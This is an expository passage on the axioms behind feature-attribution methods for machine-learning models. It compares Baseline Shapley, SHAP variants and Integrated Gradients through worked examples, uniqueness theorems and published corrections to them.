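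Chen and colleagues warn against confusing axioms about the game with axioms about the model. The Shapley value satisfies the game versions for any value function v, but we learn little about the model from this unless v reflects the model's properties. In Baseline Shapley, it does. If the model's output doesn't depend on a feature, switching that feature between its input and baseline values never changes v, so the feature is a dummy in the game too. The game for the sum of two models is the sum of their games. If the model is symmetric in two features, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they are interchangeable in the game. Baseline Shapley also satisfies implementation invariance, because it uses only the model's outputs.

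### The cost of averaging

With 20 features there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. Many of them pass through the same subsets, so an exact calculation needs only one run per subset, or about a million runs. With 50 features it needs about 10¹⁵. Chen and colleagues note that calculating Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast for every game.

The simplest remedy is to sample orders at random. For each order, the method switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and records each change in the output. A feature's estimate is its average change over the sampled orders. With 20 features, 1,000 orders take about 20,000 runs instead of a million. Sarpong and Commey note that the estimate is unbiased and that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many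 orders.

For example, if the model is x₁·x₂·x₃, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is zero, the output stays at 0 until the last feature switches, so in each order the last feature gets all the credit. The true attribution is ⅓ each, and the estimate for a feature is the fraction of sampled orders in which it came last. The standard error is about 0.047 with 100 orders and 0.005 with 10,000. Completeness holds exactly however few orders are sampled, because the changes in each order add up to f(x) − f(x′). Symmetry holds only on average, so two features with the same true attribution will usually get slightly different estimates.

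Another method, KernelSHAP, treats the problem as a regression. It comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), in which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), the best-known family of Shapley methods for models. The attributions must satisfy completeness, and their sum over each subset S should be close to v(S) − v(∅). KernelSHAP minimises the weighted sum of squared errors, giving each subset of s features weight (n − 1)/(C(n, s)·s·(n − s)), where C(n, s) is the number of such subsets.

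In the running example, each feature alone gives an output of 1, and the two subsets have equal weight. KernelSHAP therefore minimises (1 − φ₁)² + (1 − φ₂)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, which gives (½, ½) again. KernelSHAP gives the exact Shapley values when it uses every subset, but in practice people sample them. TreeSHAP computes exact values for ensembles of decision trees, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the trees.

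### The uniqueness claim for SHAP

Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with a uniqueness theorem based on Young's. Its conditions are local accuracy (completeness), missingness (an absent feature gets zero attribution) and consistency (strong monotonicity). They claimed that the theorem did not need Young's symmetry axiom because consistency implies symmetry.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that this is wrong. Their counterexample is x₁·x₂·x₃ with all three features equal to 1, and with absent features almost always equal to 0. Instead of averaging over all orders, take only the order 1, 2, 3. The output rises when feature 3 switches, so the attributions are (0, 0, 1) instead of ⅓ each. This rule satisfies all three conditions:

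- The changes along any single order add up to the total change, so local accuracy holds.
- A feature that is absent throughout never changes the output, so missingness holds.
- Each feature's credit is one of its marginal contributions. If none of its marginal contributions falls, this one doesn't either, so consistency holds.

In the bachelor's thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (University of Amsterdam, 2025), van Batenburg gives a similar counterexample and finds the error in the original proof. Lundberg and Lee swap two features and assume that their attributions swap too, but that assumption already requires symmetry.

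The thesis also finds a mistake in the printed formula. The formula sums contributions over subsets of the present features, but its weights use the total number of features, including absent ones. In one example with two features present and one absent, the output rises by 2 but the attributions sum to only 1. The weights should count only the present features.

Adding symmetry to the list is not enough either. Suppose a present feature and an absent one would have the same effect on the output. Missingness gives the absent feature zero, so symmetry would give the present one zero too, which can contradict local accuracy. Van Batenburg's thesis therefore applies symmetry and consistency only to present features, and proves that these restricted versions, together with local accuracy and missingness, determine the Shapley value. The thesis is student work, but readers can check its counterexamples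 by hand. The mistake persists in Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, which states the theorem without symmetry.

The correction doesn't change the numbers that SHAP software produces with the standard formula. It matters for the argument because some researchers reject symmetry on purpose. Asymmetric Shapley values, for example, average only over feature orders that fit known causes and effects. They also satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency, so preferring SHAP to them requires a separate argument for treating all orders alike.

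### Applying the value layer by layer

Lundberg and Lee also proposed Deep SHAP, a faster method for neural networks that passes credit backwards unit by unit, as DeepLIFT does. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the problem with two ways of computing x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), again with a baseline of zero.

Suppose the network first computes x₁·x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃. The last multiplication has two inputs, x₁·x₂ and x₃, and each gets ½. The ½ for x₁·x₂ is split equally between x₁ and x₂, so the attributions are (¼, ¼, ½). If the network computes x₂·x₃ first, the attributions are (½, ¼, ¼). Both sets of attributions violate symmetry, and the difference between them violates implementation invariance. Baseline Shapley applied to the whole function gives ⅓ each, whichever multiplication comes first.

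Here, dividing credit in stages, with x₁·x₂ computed first, gives the average over only the four orders in which feature 3 does not come between features 1 and 2. Feature 3 comes last in two of these orders, and features 1 and 2 each come last in one.

Deep SHAP is not always exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline, although Sarpong and Commey describe it that way. The running example is a counterexample, since it can be written with only those layers as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, on which they say Deep SHAP relies, gives (¾, ¼) at (3, 1), while Baseline Shapley gives (½, ½). Unlike sampling error, this difference does not shrink with more computation. Deep SHAP may still be a useful approximation when exact values are too hard to compute, but its results are not guaranteed to satisfy the Shapley axioms.

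### Features with continuous values

Shapley's theorem assumes that a player is either in a group or not. Most features in machine learning can also take values between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that in that setting, infinitely many attribution rules satisfy completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity.

One reason is that symmetry is a weaker requirement for models than for games. In the running example, either feature alone raises the output to 1, so the two are interchangeable as players in a game. But their input values differ (3 and 1), so symmetry for models does not require equal credit. The uniqueness proof therefore fails at its second step, which uses symmetry to divide each interaction equally.

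One such alternative is the earlier rule that gives every interaction to whichever feature moved further from its baseline. In the running example, feature 1 moved further, so it receives the whole interaction of −1 and the attributions are (0, 1). Any fixed weighted average of this rule and Baseline Shapley also satisfies the axioms, so infinitely many rules satisfy them.

These alternatives depend on the units of the features, but others do not. Sundararajan and Najmi describe one that divides each feature's move from baseline to input into several equal steps and applies the Shapley value with each step as a separate player. A feature's attribution is the sum of the credits for its steps. With one step per feature, this is Baseline Shapley, which gives (½, ½) in the running example. With two steps each, feature 1 moves by 1.5 at a time and feature 2 by 0.5, and the attributions are (⅔,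 ⅓).

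## What does proportionality require, and why does it lead to Integrated Gradients?

Splitting each feature's move into two steps changed the attributions in the running example from (½, ½) to (⅔, ⅓), which is closer to the 3 to 1 ratio of the feature values. The proportionality axiom requires the attributions to match that ratio exactly. The axiom comes from cost sharing and is easiest to justify in terms of money.

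Suppose two investors put 3 million and 1 million into a venture whose profit equals the total invested, up to a cap of 1 million. In millions, the profit is min(1, x₁ + x₂). Baseline Shapley pays each investor half a million, because either investment alone would have earned the full profit. The larger investor can object that every unit of money contributed equally to the profit. She could also raise her payment to 750,000 by investing 1 million under each of three names, because Baseline Shapley would then pay each of the four equal investors a quarter of the profit. If the venture pays in proportion to the money invested, she gets 750,000 however many names she uses.

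**Proportionality.** If f depends only on the sum x₁ + … + xₙ and the baseline is zero, then there is a number c such that aᵢ(f) = c·xᵢ for every i

Completeness then requires c to be the change in output divided by the sum of the features, provided that sum isn't zero. In the running example c is ¼, so the attributions are (¾, ¼).

### When are features of the same kind?

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible at first glance for costs than for models, and that whether it is appropriate depends on the application. Even in cost sharing, it doesn't suit every case. If one investor contributes money and another contributes a patent, there is no common measure of their contributions for setting proportional payments.

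Features are clearly of the same kind when they are amounts in one unit that the model adds up, such as monthly payments or counts of similar words. The choice of how finely to divide such amounts is often arbitrary. For example, a dataset might record a year's spending in one column or in twelve monthly columns. If the model uses only total spending, proportionality gives the year the same total credit either way.

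Income and age are measured in different units, but a model can convert them to a common unit. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve, so all the products are in the same unit. If attributions don't depend on the features' original units, proportionality can be applied to the products, and each feature's credit is proportional to its weight times its value.

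The user may still not want proportional credit. Suppose a lending model approves a loan when there is at least one unit of evidence for it, and an applicant's income provides three units and her guarantor provides one. Proportionality gives income ¾ of the credit. A lender who considers either one sufficient on its own may prefer to give them half each.

### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated Gradients belongs to a family of rules called path methods. A path method moves the features gradually from the baseline to the input and credits each feature with the changes in output that its own movement produces. If γ(t) is the position at time t, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, then

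aᵢ(f) = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt.

The first factor is the output's slope with respect to feature i, and the second is the speed at which feature i is moving.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of line integrals. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t). Integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′). Integrating each term separately gives the attributions, so they add up to the same total. Path methods also satisfy the dummy axiom, because an unused feature has zero slope everywhere. If the choice of path doesn't depend on the model, they also satisfy linearity, because the slope of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the slopes, and likewise for integrals. They satisfy implementation invariance because slopes depend only on the function.

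The path affects the attributions because the model's slope with respect to one feature can depend on the values of the others. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate this with x₁·x₂ and paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Feature 1's attribution is the area under the path in the unit square, and feature 2's is the area above it. The attributions are (⅓, ⅔) along the curve x₂ = x₁² and (½, ½) along the straight line.

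Integrated Gradients uses the straight line γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′), so each feature moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ:

aᵢ(f) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

A feature's attribution is therefore its total change from the baseline times the output's average slope with respect to that feature along the line. With a black baseline, the points on the line are dimmer copies of the picture. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the method for neural networks in 2017 and noted that it corresponds to a cost-sharing method that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at points along the line, usually 20 to 300.

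In the running example, the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) passes through the points (3t, t), where the features add up to 4t. Both slopes are 1 until the sum reaches 1 at t = ¼, and 0 after that because the output is flat. The average slope is therefore ¼ for each feature, and the attributions are 3 × ¼ = ¾ and 1 × ¼ = ¼.

These are the proportional shares, and the same holds whenever f = g(x₁ + … + xₙ) and the baseline is zero. At each point, all features have the same slope, which is the slope of g at the sum of their values, so their average slopes are also equal. Each attribution is then the feature's value times that common average.

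### Kinks

A network with ReLUs has no defined slope where a ReLU switches on or off. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that completeness holds if the function is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that these conditions are not enough. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1.

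The repaired theorem requires that the function's steepness be limited, which rules out the staircase, and that its gradient exist at almost every point of the path. The second condition can fail for ordinary functions such as max(x₁, x₂). The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along this function's kink, so Integrated Gradients is undefined there. Inputs on either side of the kink get very different attributions. The attributions are (1.01, 0) at the input (1.01, 1) and (0, 1.01) at (1, 1.01). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* identifies a class of functions for which attributions can be this sensitive to the input.

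Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, softplus, and gradually sharpen it. If the line from the baseline to the input meets kinks only at isolated points, the attributions for the smoothed network approach those for the original. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), the smoothed function gives ½ to each input, which seems a reasonable value to use because the formula gives none there.

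### From Shapley's orders to a straight line

Baseline Shapley also uses paths. Each order of switching features on gives a path along the edges of a box with the baseline and the input at opposite corners. Baseline Shapley averages the attributions from these paths.

Splitting each feature's move into more and more steps connects the two rules, as Sundararajan and Najmi show. With m steps per feature, feature 1 in the running example moves by 3/m at a time and feature 2 by 1/m:

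| Steps per feature | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Baseline Shapley) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.259 |
| Limit (Integrated Gradients) | 0.750 | 0.250 |

With many small steps in random order, each feature will have taken close to half of its steps by the halfway point, close to a quarter by the quarter point, and so on. Almost all the random paths therefore stay close to the straight line, and for a smooth f the average attribution approaches that of Integrated Gradients. This is the same effect as investing under several names, with each investor splitting her money into many tiny investments that are all paid alike under the Shapley value.

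### The uniqueness claims of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients is special using two claims that turned out to be false. The first was that only path methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. The second was that, among path methods, only the straight line satisfies symmetry.

The first claim comes from a 2004 cost-sharing theorem by Eric Friedman. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* lists the theorem's assumptions: the cost is zero at zero demand, it never falls as demand rises, and no share is negative. Without these assumptions, even paths that double back satisfy the four axioms. For example, a path for x₁·x₂ could go once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Feature 1 loses 1 when it falls from 1 to 0, because x₂ is then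 1, and gains nothing when it rises, because x₂ is then 0. Feature 2 gains 1 each of the two times it rises. The attributions are (−1, 2), which add up to 1 as completeness requires, but feature 1 gets negative credit even though raising it never lowers the output.

One further axiom excludes such paths:

**Non-decreasing positivity.** If the output never falls as the features move from baseline to input, in whatever order, then no attribution is negative

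The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are monotone path methods, in which no feature reverses direction along the path, and averages of them. Averages are included because averaging preserves all four axioms. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both belong to this class, so the four axioms don't rule out either one.

The second claim fails because symmetry applies only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value. Lerma and Lucas construct a rule that uses straight lines in those cases and curves in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simpler example for features between 0 and 1, in which feature i follows

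γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

Two features that move equally far from the baseline have the same exponent, so they change at the same rate. With x₁·x₂ at (1, ½) and baseline zero, the exponents are 1 and ¼, so feature 2 covers more of its distance early in the path. The attributions are then (0.4, 0.1) instead of the (0.25, 0.25) that Integrated Gradients gives. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger axiom, which requires two interchangeable features to swap credits when they swap values. This still allows paths other than the straight line, as long as they come in mirror-image pairs.

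Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and would not replace straight lines with a more complicated path without a justification. Their result invalidates a proof of uniqueness but does not show a flaw in the method.

### Units of measurement

The curved path above depends on how far each feature moves, and therefore on its units. Another axiom rules out this dependence.

**Affine scale invariance.** Suppose feature i is re-expressed as c·xᵢ + d, with c ≠ 0, and the model is adjusted so that it returns the same outputs. Then no attribution changes

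If a model takes a temperature in Fahrenheit, we can give it Celsius instead and add a step that converts the value back to Fahrenheit. The predictions stay the same, so the attributions should too. The axiom covers only shifts and stretches, because a conversion such as taking logarithms would bend the straight line from the baseline to the input.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance. They first change the units so that every feature that moves goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, which lets symmetry apply to every pair of these features. If one feature were larger than another on some stretch of the path, the two would get unequal credit for a function that equals their product on that stretch and is constant elsewhere. The features must therefore be equal at every point on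 the path, so the path is a straight line, and it remains straight when the units are changed back.

This repairs the argument from 2017, but it applies only to rules that use a single path. Baseline Shapley also satisfies both axioms, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it averages over several paths, an exception Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted. Simplicity and speed are reasons to choose a single path over an average, but they are practical advantages and have little to do with fairness.

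### How proportionality determines the rule

Proportionality excludes Baseline Shapley. In 2020, Sundararajan and Najmi claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, proportionality and symmetry. They turned any attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems. They shifted each feature so that its baseline was zero, then flipped the sign of any feature whose input value was negative. If the function still decreased anywhere, they added a linear function steep enough to prevent this. For example, x₁·x₂ − x₁ can decrease as x₁ rises, but adding x₁ + x₂ gives x₁·x₂ + x₂, which never decreases for non-negative values. By linearity, the attributions for the original function are those for the sum minus those for the linear function.

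The gap was once again the sign of the shares. The cost-sharing theorem they relied on covers only methods that never give negative shares, and their axioms didn't guarantee this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add non-decreasing positivity and prove that Integrated Gradients is the only rule that satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. The proof has four steps:

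1. Start with a baseline of zero, non-negative feature values and a smooth function that never falls. Non-decreasing positivity makes all attributions non-negative, so the rule is a cost-sharing method. Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin proved in 1999 that only the Aumann–Shapley method satisfies proportionality and affine scale invariance in this setting.
2. If the function can fall, add a linear function that stops it from falling, then use linearity to subtract the linear function's attributions.
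3. Use affine scale invariance to extend the result to every other baseline and input.
4. For a ReLU network, find smooth functions that approximate it and whose slopes for feature i are never above the network's. By non-decreasing positivity, the network's attribution to feature i is at least as large as theirs, and so at least as large as the Integrated Gradients value they approach. Approximating from above shows that it is no larger either.

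The 1999 theorem supplies most of the proof, but a short calculation shows how an axiom about sums can determine the credit for a product. The product x₁·x₂ equals ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²]. At (3, 1), the first square is 16, and proportionality gives 12 to feature 1 and 4 to feature 2. By dummy and completeness, x₁² gives 9 to feature 1 and x₂² gives 1 to feature 2. By linearity, the credit for the product is then ½(12 − 9) = 1.5 for feature 1 and ½(4 − 1) = 1.5 for feature 2.

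A similar calculation works for x₁²·x₂, which equals ⅙[(2x₁ + x₂)³ − 2(x₁ + x₂)³ − 6x₁³ + x₂³]. At (1, 1), the first cube is 27 and its two terms, 2x₁ and x₂, are 2 and 1, so after a change of units proportionality divides the 27 into 18 and 9. Dividing the other cubes the same way and combining the results gives (⅔, ⅓). Any polynomial can be broken up into powers of weighted sums like this, so proportionality has consequences far beyond models that add up similar features. Someone who accepts it only for such models, as the story about investors suggests, can't combine it with linearity to get a rule for every model.

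### Equal slopes, equal credit per unit

Another of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's theorems uses an axiom that doesn't involve sums or investors. The credit per unit of feature i is its attribution divided by its change from the baseline, aᵢ(f)/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

**Symmetric monotonicity.** If the slope of f with respect to feature i is nowhere greater than the slope of g with respect to feature j, anywhere between baseline and input, then i's credit per unit in f is no greater than j's in g. A feature that does not move gets zero

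If one more unit of income never raises a credit score by more than one more unit of savings does, then income's attribution per unit can't exceed that of savings. Young, who had based the Shapley value on strong monotonicity, used a version of this axiom for cost sharing in 1985.

Symmetric monotonicity implies proportionality. In a function of the sum, all features have the same slope everywhere, so none can get more credit per unit than another. Baseline Shapley violates it in the running example, where feature 1 gets ½ for 3 units, or ⅙ per unit, and feature 2 gets ½ for a single unit. (The kink in this function calls for a version of the axiom that uses small finite changes instead of slopes.)

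Among rules that satisfy completeness, dummy and linearity, only Integrated Gradients satisfies symmetric monotonicity. For machine learning, this may be a better argument than the one about investors, because it requires only that credit follow the model's response to each feature. But symmetric monotonicity is defined by comparing the model's slopes for different features, which describe the effects of small changes, so a user who cares about the effect of switching a whole feature on or off has less reason to accept it.

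### Credit for powers

The last of the four theorems starts from monomials, which are products of powers of the features. Take f = x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at (2, 2), with a baseline of zero. The output is 2¹⁰¹. Changing only one feature from 0 to 2 leaves the output at 0, so Baseline Shapley gives each feature half. Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 100/101 of the output and feature 2 the remaining 1/101. At the point (2t, 2t) on the straight line from the baseline to the input, the slope with respect to feature 1 is 100·(2t)¹⁰⁰. Multiplying this slope by the feature's change of 2 and integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives (100/101)·2¹⁰¹.

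Integrated Gradients divides a monomial in proportion to the exponents, regardless of the feature values. If we treat x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ as a product of 101 factors with equal shares, feature 1 supplies 100 of them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the division by exponents equitable, and call an equal split between the two features naive given the structure of the function. But the equal split is also defensible, because the product is zero if either feature is zero, so both are equally necessary for the output.

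The theorem extends from monomials to other functions through Taylor approximations, polynomials that match a function more and more closely around the baseline. If a rule divides each monomial's value among its inputs in proportion to their exponents, and its attributions for the Taylor approximations approach its attribution for the function itself, the rule must be Integrated Gradients.

| Rules considered | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
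|---|---|
| Monotone path methods with a single path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All rules that compare an input with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All rules that compare an input with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All rules that compare an input with a baseline | Division of monomials by exponents, continuity of Taylor approximations |

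The first two theorems cover smooth functions, and they cover ReLU networks wherever Integrated Gradients is defined. The third covers ReLU networks if we add non-decreasing positivity or use the finite-change version of symmetric monotonicity. The fourth covers only smooth functions.

Sarpong and Commey see the agreement between different sets of axioms as support for Integrated Gradients, but add that each set fixes the class of rules and the path in advance. This is partly true of the first theorem, which assumes a single monotone path but doesn't require it to be straight. The other three don't assume a path, but each includes an axiom that already favours Integrated Gradients, so someone who prefers Baseline Shapley can reject that axiom and keep the rest. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and present the less common axioms as a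 guide to where Integrated Gradients is preferable.

### Noise from flat stretches of the path

In the running example, the flat stretch of the path adds nothing to the attributions because both slopes are zero there. But the output can also stay flat along a path while individual slopes are large. The function x₁ − 3x₂ is 0 along the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), yet Integrated Gradients gives (3, −3). Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so large positive and negative attributions can cancel out.

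Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much of this happens in three image classifiers. For each of 2,500 photographs, they split the path at the point where the output had completed 90% of its change. In Inception-v3, that point came 28% of the way along the path on average. The remaining 72% of the path contributed a tenth of the change in output, but its attributions were about 2.5 times as large as those from the first part, ignoring signs. For the other two networks, the ratio was about 1.8 and 1.7.

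The researchers then kept only the attributions from the first part, a method they call Split IG. Its rankings scored better when they removed pixels and measured the effect on the output, at 0.284 for Inception-v3 compared with 0.249 for the full path. Its attributions also changed less when they added slight noise to the picture. The gain in the removal test is modest, and the altered pictures may be unlike anything in the training data. Split IG also satisfies completeness only approximately, since its attributions add up to 90% of the change in output. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows more generally that weighting some parts of the path more than others breaks completeness, except in special cases such as when the output changes only where the weight is 1.

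### Other paths

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, changed the path instead. They found that the gradients along the straight line were often large but pointed mostly in other directions, so irrelevant pixels could accumulate credit. At each step, their method takes the pixels that haven't yet reached their final values and moves only the 10% with the smallest slopes. The path can stray far from the straight line, so one version forces it to return at set points called anchors.

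They tested how well the attributions picked out the regions that people had marked in the pictures, with 1 as a perfect score. On ImageNet photographs with an Inception network, Guided Integrated Gradients scored 0.712, compared with 0.655 for Integrated Gradients. On retinal scans, it scored 0.619 without anchors and 0.863 with 20 of them, compared with 0.833 for Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a network's internal layers, scored 0.761 on the same ImageNet task, higher than Guided Integrated Gradients on its own. As with the butterfly on its leaf, such a test can't show whether a network uses only the marked region.

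Kapishnikov and colleagues show that their method satisfies completeness, dummy and implementation invariance, and give a proof of symmetry. They leave additivity, a part of linearity, for further study, but it fails in a small example. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline zero, the two slopes stay equal, so both features move together and get ½ each. For 5x₁, feature 1 gets 5. For the sum x₁·x₂ + 5x₁, feature 2 has the smaller slope at the start, so it moves all the way first, while x₁ is still 0, and gets nothing. Feature 1 then gets 6, whereas linearity requires 5½ for feature 1 and ½ for feature 2. Which feature moves first also depends on the features' units, so affine scale invariance fails too, although this matters less for pixels, which all share a unit.

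Researchers have continued to propose new paths. *IG2* (2024) uses the model's gradients to construct both the path and the baseline, so that the path leaves flat regions quickly. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) argue that straight paths can give flawed attributions, and replace them with geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines in a curved space.

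*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) instead builds its path from the difference between the input and the baseline, adding coarse structure first and then fine detail. Since the path doesn't depend on the model, completeness and linearity hold. The paper claims to keep all the axiomatic guarantees of Integrated Gradients, but the method can't satisfy every axiom discussed here. By the theorem on proportionality, any rule other than Integrated Gradients that satisfies completeness and linearity must violate at least one of affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.

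*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) is more explicit about what it gives up. Its method follows paths through a graph of causes and effects that the user supplies. The paper proves that the method satisfies five of the six axioms from 2017, in some cases only under extra conditions on the graph. The axiom it does not satisfy appears to be dummy, which would make sense for a rule that credits causes for their effects through other features. In the earlier example of a lending model that uses postcode but not race, such a rule could give race some credit if the graph links race to postcode.

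## Where do the two rules disagree, and which axiom decides?

Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions on many simple models. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove this for any sum of smooth one-feature functions and for any product of different features, such as x₁·x₂·x₃, whatever the baseline. By linearity, the rules also agree on weighted sums of these, which covers many regression models with interaction terms. They can differ when a feature enters an interaction as a power, as in x₁·x₂², or when several features meet at a kink, as in max(x₁, x₂). With a baseline of zero:

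| Function | Input | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | (3, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| x₁·x₂² | (1, 1) | (⅓, ⅔) | (½, ½) |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | (5, 1) | (180, 36) | (170, 46) |
| max(x₁, x₂) | (5, 1) | (5, 0) | (4.5, 0.5) |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (5, 1) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (3, 1) | (¾, ¼) | (½, ½) |

### The cube and the minimum

At (5, 1), the function (x₁ + x₂)³ equals 216. Because the function depends only on the sum of the features, Integrated Gradients divides the output 5 to 1, which gives feature 1 a share of 180. Baseline Shapley gives feature 1 a share of 170, the average of the 125 it adds if it switches first and the 215 it adds if it switches second.

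The difference of 10 comes from the two middle terms of the expanded cube, x₁³ + 3x₁²x₂ + 3x₁x₂² + x₂³ = 125 + 75 + 15 + 1. Baseline Shapley splits each of these terms in half. Integrated Gradients splits them in proportion to their exponents, so feature 1 gets 50 of the 75 and 5 of the 15. Sundararajan and Najmi find Integrated Gradients' overall 5 to 1 division somewhat more principled.

The two rules also disagree about the minimum of two features, and this case is harder to judge. Suppose a lender calculates one limit from an applicant's income and another from her collateral, then offers the smaller. If the income limit is 5 and the collateral limit is 1, the loan is 1. The straight line from the baseline (0, 0) passes through the points (5t, t), where collateral is always the smaller limit, so Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to collateral, the limit that holds the loan down.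 Baseline Shapley raises the limits from 0 to their actual values one at a time. Because the loan needs both limits, it stays at 0 until the second is raised, and that one gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each limit ½.

The preprint of Sundararajan and Najmi's paper gives Baseline Shapley's attributions for this example as 2.5 and −1.5, which don't follow from the paper's definition. Those figures would result from taking the minimum over only the features that are present, so that income alone would give a loan of 5. Baseline Shapley instead sets the absent feature to 0. It also can't give a negative attribution here, because raising a feature never lowers the minimum. Sundararajan and Najmi justify the figures by saying that x₁ pushes the minimum up and x₂ pushes it down, but this doesn't fit the correct attributions. Their conclusion that neither rule is obviously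 better on this example still seems right.

### Demand monotonicity

Now suppose the applicant's collateral limit is 1 and her income limit rises from 0.9 to 1.1.

| Income limit | Loan | Income's credit, Integrated Gradients | Income's credit, Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Her income and her loan both went up, but under Integrated Gradients the credit for income fell from 0.9 to 0. This violates an axiom from cost sharing:

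**Demand monotonicity.** If f never falls as xᵢ rises, then raising feature i's value in the input, with everything else fixed, never lowers aᵢ(f)

In cost sharing, the axiom stops people from lowering their own bills by demanding more. It compares one feature's credit at two inputs, while proportionality compares the credits of different features at one input.

The failure can also occur in functions without a kink like the minimum's. For example, two resistors in parallel have a joint resistance of x₁·x₂/(x₁ + x₂), which has no kink at positive values. If x₂ is 1 and x₁ rises from 1 to 3, the joint resistance rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Feature 1's credit falls from 0.25 to about 0.19 under Integrated Gradients but rises from 0.25 to 0.375 under Baseline Shapley.

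Raising x₁ tilts the straight line, which can move it out of a region where x₁ received credit. The paths that Baseline Shapley uses run along the edges of a box, so raising x₁ only lengthens the stretch on which x₁ changes. Each of feature 1's marginal contributions is the output with x₁ at its input value minus the output with x₁ at its baseline value. Raising the input value doesn't change the second term, and it can't lower the first if f never falls as x₁ rises. Baseline Shapley therefore satisfies demand monotonicity for every function.

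Baseline Shapley fails the other axiom, Proportionality. It gives (½, ½) instead of the required (¾, ¼) in the running example, and a ratio of about 3.7 to 1 instead of 5 to 1 for the cube.

### The theorem for Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi use demand monotonicity to single out Baseline Shapley. Their full theorem is that, under some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only rule that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. The version they print for attributions omits completeness, although the cost-sharing theorem it is based on includes that axiom. Without completeness the claim is false, because a rule that gives every feature zero satisfies the other five axioms.

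The cost-sharing theorem comes from Friedman and Moulin's *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus* (1999). They show that the only methods satisfying additivity, dummy, scale invariance and demand monotonicity are weighted averages over the orders in which features can switch. Adding symmetry makes the weights equal.

Sundararajan and Najmi extended this result to models using the same reduction to cost sharing as for Integrated Gradients, so this proof has the same gap, which is that it doesn't rule out negative shares. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) illustrates the gap with a rule for one feature that gives it f(x′) − f(x), which is the right amount with the wrong sign.

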